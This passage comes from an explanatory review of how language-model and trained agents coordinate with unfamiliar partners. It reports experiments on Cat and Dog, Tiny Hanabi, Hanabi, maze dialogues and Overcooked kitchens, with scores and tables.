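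Most of the trained agents described so far fit these conditions less well. An agent that learned by self-play to keep right in a corridor will go on blocking a partner who keeps left, so it isn't consistent. Hu and colleagues' separately trained self-play agents for Hanabi weren't compatible either. Agents with memory can adapt to the kinds of partner they met in training, but nothing limits their regret with other kinds.

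The data requirement is also hard to meet outside small matrix games. Recordings seldom include what each person wanted. In Overcooked, even ten time steps allow far too many sequences of joint actions to count how people acted after each one. A practical version would need a network that generalises from the sequences in its training data to new ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover the network's errors.

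## How do language-model agents fare with unfamiliar partners?

The agents described so far learned their policies by playing a game many times. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can join a game it has never practised. It reads a description of the rules, its role and the events so far, writes out some reasoning, and chooses an action, all without any change to its weights. It usually has no separate partner model, so any prediction of what its partner will do is implicit in that reasoning.

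Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they may have learned conventions that people use, and they can interpret labels that most game-playing networks ignore. But they have to distinguish a convention that a stranger is likely to share from one that merely seems plausible.

### Cat and Dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested how language-model agents fare with unfamiliar partners in the Cat and Dog game, which has been used to illustrate off-belief learning. Alice can signal the animal to Bob with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one and gains 0.5 for declining to guess.

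Suppose Bob will guess, and let p be the probability that he reads the light as Alice means it. Signalling then earns

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

on average. Removing the wall earns 5, so signalling pays only if p is above 0.75. With two opposite codes and no agreement, p is only about 0.5. Bob's threshold is lower, because he gives up only 0.5 by guessing. If p is 0.6, he should guess when he sees a signal, but Alice should have removed the wall instead.

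Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent chooses one action at a time, while a code agent writes a program for both roles before the game starts. The researchers told the agents that they would play with independently developed partners and should try to coordinate with them.

Each model faced the same situation 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned on the light for a cat, which worked with a copy of itself but often failed with other models. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only the light.

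The code agents used GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The average score was 9.75 when a program played with a copy of itself, 2.41 when it played with a program written separately by the same model, and −0.51 when it played with a program by a different model. Claude's programs averaged −7.50 with one another, so most of them must have used opposite codes, though there were only six programs from each model.

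### Why an arbitrary code seemed natural

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and that removing the wall was safe, but it still tried for the 10 points. It reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so a lit lamp should mean "cat". GPT-5.2 took the light to be a warning, which made "dog" the natural meaning, and it didn't consider declining.

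Hayler and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid giving up the 5 points by using a signal that required none. The models then presented the code they had picked as the obvious one. The researchers think this reflects both weak reasoning about the partner and a failure to recognise that no code had been agreed, but their experiments can't separate the two.

If a model had a stable idea of which code is natural, it could safely use that code with a copy of itself. The researchers therefore told the text agents that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall about 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. The models acted as if a shared code existed, although copies of the same model did not share one.

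Many code agents relied on alphabetical or numerical order. Cat comes before dog, so they matched "cat" with the first state of the light. Some programs put "on" first, while others put "off" first because they treated off and on as 0 and 1. The animals' order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Text agents were also sensitive to wording. When the two signals became a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often and the two smaller models less often, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

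### Larger models and longer reasoning

More reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse. Its average with a copy of itself fell from 3.23 points at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. Scores for Grok 4.1 Fast also tended to fall, but the differences were within the margin of error. Three newer models improved with effort. The table shows how often each removed the wall as Alice:

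| Model | Low effort (%) | Medium effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable overall than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Stronger models have come out since, and these results are a weak basis for predicting how they would play.

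### Labels that help and labels that mislead

Labels can also give strangers a convention they share. In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds a card marked 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before responding. In one version, the first player can use A and C to stand for the two cards in either order. The players earn 10 points if they share a code, while B earns 8 without one. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores labels, such as Other-Play, would earn only 8. In the original version, only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs still matched A with 1 and C with 2, and the average fell to 6.48.

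Hayler and colleagues also let agents choose between a lever worth 1.01 points and one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the more valuable lever. Either choice is sensible, but the two models fail when paired because they choose different levers.

Text agents did well in Hint-Guess, where one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which of the other's cards is the target. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast played in pairs with one another. In three kinds of situation, all four always gave the hint a person would give. In the hardest kind, where the right hint doesn't resemble the target at all, they did so 94% of the time. Code agents did poorly because their programs fell back on sorting the cards or counting positions.

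Text agents using Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of nine tasks, even though each played with a copy of itself. In one task, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for two turns in a row. They need to take turns, but they aren't told who should go first. The bridge collapsed in about one in seven of Grok's games. GPT-5.2 avoided collapses but took too long in 10% of its games.

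### Principles agreed in writing

Hayler and colleagues propose replacing the shared training method of zero-shot coordination with a short text that every developer adds to the prompt, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under their handwritten version, the agent should reject any action that relies on a code with an equally good alternative, or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. This rule covers much of what Other-Play enforces in training.

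With these written principles, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 removed the wall in every game of Cat and Dog and earned 5 points. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 then played with one another. Without the principles, mixed pairs averaged about 2.9 points. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised this to about 4.8, but one pair still averaged −1. With the principles, every pair earned 5 points in every game. Each pair played only five games per condition, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain, but the written principles were clearly reliable.

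Alice doesn't need a partner who has read the text, because any competent Bob can name an animal he sees. Bob gains less if he alone has read it. He declines to guess, which gets him 0.5 and avoids the risk of losing 10.

In longer games, the principles can make players too cautious. Over ten rounds of a similar game, players can try a code, see whether it worked and keep using it. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both paid to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50. In the bridge game, the principles stopped the collapses in Grok's games, but the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other. Among code agents, the principles raised the cross-model average in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46 but helped little in most other tasks.

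The researchers also had GPT-5.4 search for better principles by repeatedly editing the text and keeping versions that improved coordination between programs Grok 4.1 Fast had written separately. The search used only Cat and Dog and the bridge game. It produced one sentence, which recommends actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have. When Grok played as a text agent, which the search had never tested, it scored higher with this sentence than with the handwritten text. Other models' programs also improved modestly.

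### Conventions added by fine-tuning

Developers can also cause clashes between models by training them to follow different local rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5. The researchers trained one to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In the tests, GPT-4 Vision described a road scene and each GPT-3.5 model chose an action.

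The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while untuned models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The failures have little to do with the limited ability of GPT-3.5, an old model. Each specialised model followed the rule it had been taught, and a more capable model that followed the same rule just as strictly would have the same problem. To avoid it, the model would need to recognise that the other car follows a different rule, or have time to ask.

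### When partners can talk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that better communication will solve many coordination problems of this kind. When agents share a goal, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it, but only if they all understand the announcement in the same way.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes of six by six squares. Each of two agents received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score was

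(a − b)/a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still left to the goal. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

As a baseline, each model also solved mazes alone, either with the full map or with both partial maps. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did noticeably worse with the two partial maps. Nearly all the models did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5 nano.

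In one conversation, two Grok-3 agents both described squares by pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. Neither agent discovered the mistake, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are written the same way in either order. Stronger models tended to prevent such errors in their first message. OpenAI's o3 proposed a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but didn't say how to refer to positions.

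The order of speaking mattered. A team of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's less precise style and planned only a few steps ahead instead of first establishing the whole map. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weak models that then finished the task without it. o3 helped less when it took over from a weak model later in the conversation.

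A team of two different models usually did no better than two copies of the stronger model, and could do worse than two copies of either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, each scored higher with a copy of itself than they did together. Grok-3-mini was an unusually good partner. It challenged wrong moves and rechecked the map instead of giving in, and its scores with other models stayed close to its score with a copy of itself.

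Agreement in words doesn't guarantee the right action either. In *CoopReflect* (2025), driving agents based on GPT-4o mini failed to coordinate even when they could send messages. Some messages didn't convey what the other driver needed, and others made sense to people but the driver receiving them didn't give the right commands. Agents collided less often when they reviewed their own mistakes, and succeeded more often still when they debriefed together and agreed on a strategy. But a joint debriefing is a form of prior agreement, which strangers don't have.

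### Hanabi without training

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models play Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. They tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest describes the current state of the game. A richer one adds strategy advice, lists the possible identities of every card given the hints so far, and asks the model to calculate probabilities. The third leaves out these lists, so each player has to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

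Models trained to reason at length scored above 13 out of 25 with the simplest prompt, while other models stayed below 10. With the richer prompt, the best models averaged about 15 to 18. Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four, and o3 scored slightly higher than Grok-3-mini with two players. When the models had to keep their own notes, average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Ramesh and colleagues, experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23 points.

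They tested only one combination of different models. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points with their own notes, and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok-3-mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Hu and colleagues' experiments with Other-Play showed that separately trained self-play agents do far worse than this when mixed. One possible reason is that the language models relied less on private codes that a different partner wouldn't understand. In a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues still traced most failures to mismatched conventions. The receiver of a hint often assumed, for example, that all hinted cards should be played when the giver hadn't meant this.

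In 2025, the organisers of the Hanabi challenge with human proxies tested DeepSeek-R1 without training it on the game. With two players, it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the H-Group conventions that the proxies follow. The median was 0 in both cases. With three players, it averaged 14.38 without the description and 14.62 with it, both slightly above the 14.03 of the best agent trained within the challenge's data limit. With only 100 games per condition, the standard error could be as high as 1.25 points, so the three-player lead may be chance. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Ramesh and colleagues, who let teams keep their points after losing all three lives.

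Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 decisions from o3's games, with a rating for each possible move. With the richer prompt, its average rose by 7.5 points to about 12.3. The training also raised the success rate from about 61% to 72% in a different game, in which ten agents each propose a number and learn only whether the total is too high or too low. But both the training games and the tests used teams of identical models, so the results don't show whether this training helps with strangers.

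Asking agents to think about what the others will do can also improve group play. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts raised success rates for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 in a task where agents received feedback only about the whole group. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to coordinate. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with the group's results.

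### Acting on an explicit partner model

A language-model agent can also use a separate program to track its partner. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent for Overcooked-style kitchens. GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 chooses the agent's next job, such as chopping or washing up, and simpler controllers carry it out. The tracking program treats the possible jobs as types and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the partner's current job from its recent actions.

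The agent sets its prior by counting how often the partner has already done each job and adding one to every count. If there are four jobs and the partner has washed up three times, washing up has a prior probability of 4/7 and each other job 1/7. If the partner then makes two moves that are each four times as likely for chopping as for washing up, the odds change from 4 to 1 for washing up to 4 to 1 for chopping. The agent gets these likelihoods from its own controllers, so it assumes that the partner carries out a job the way it would, and it could misjudge a partner who works differently.

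When the agent has a confident, stable estimate of its partner's job and the partner does something very unlikely under that estimate, the agent interrupts its own job and asks the language model for a new plan. Goel and colleagues compared this with ProAgent, an earlier agent that also plans with a language model but finishes its current job before replanning. In an open kitchen, both agents identified the partner's job correctly about 79% of the time. Even when their estimates were right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41% of decisions, and the new agent did so in 20%. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the figures were 38% and 28%. Since ProAgent's estimates were just as accurate, much of its difficulty was evidently in using them.

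Interrupting the current job also seemed to help more than describing the estimate in the prompt. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent scored 1,080 points with neither, 1,190 with the description alone, 1,405 with interruptions alone and 1,533 with both. Scores varied by more than 400 points between runs, so these differences are uncertain. An agent that made a new plan every ten steps did about as well, at 1,490, but it interrupted itself 43 times per game instead of twice.

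The test partners were 12 trained agents with different preferences for kitchen jobs. The table gives average scores over all of them for the versions using GPT-4o. GAMMA is Liang and colleagues' method of training with generated partners, and TALENTS is another method based on reinforcement learning:

| Kitchen | ProAgent | With partner tracking | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 556 | 1,097 | 747 | 904 |
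| Ring | 248 | 467 | 879 | 1,064 |
| Forced Coordination | 3 | 14 | 55 | 42 |

Tracking the partner roughly doubled ProAgent's score in the first two kitchens. This put it ahead of both trained agents in the open kitchen, but they stayed well ahead in the ring, where the cooks have less room to pass each other. Goel and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the language model's planning. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 barely changed the averages, which were 1,080, 487 and 18.
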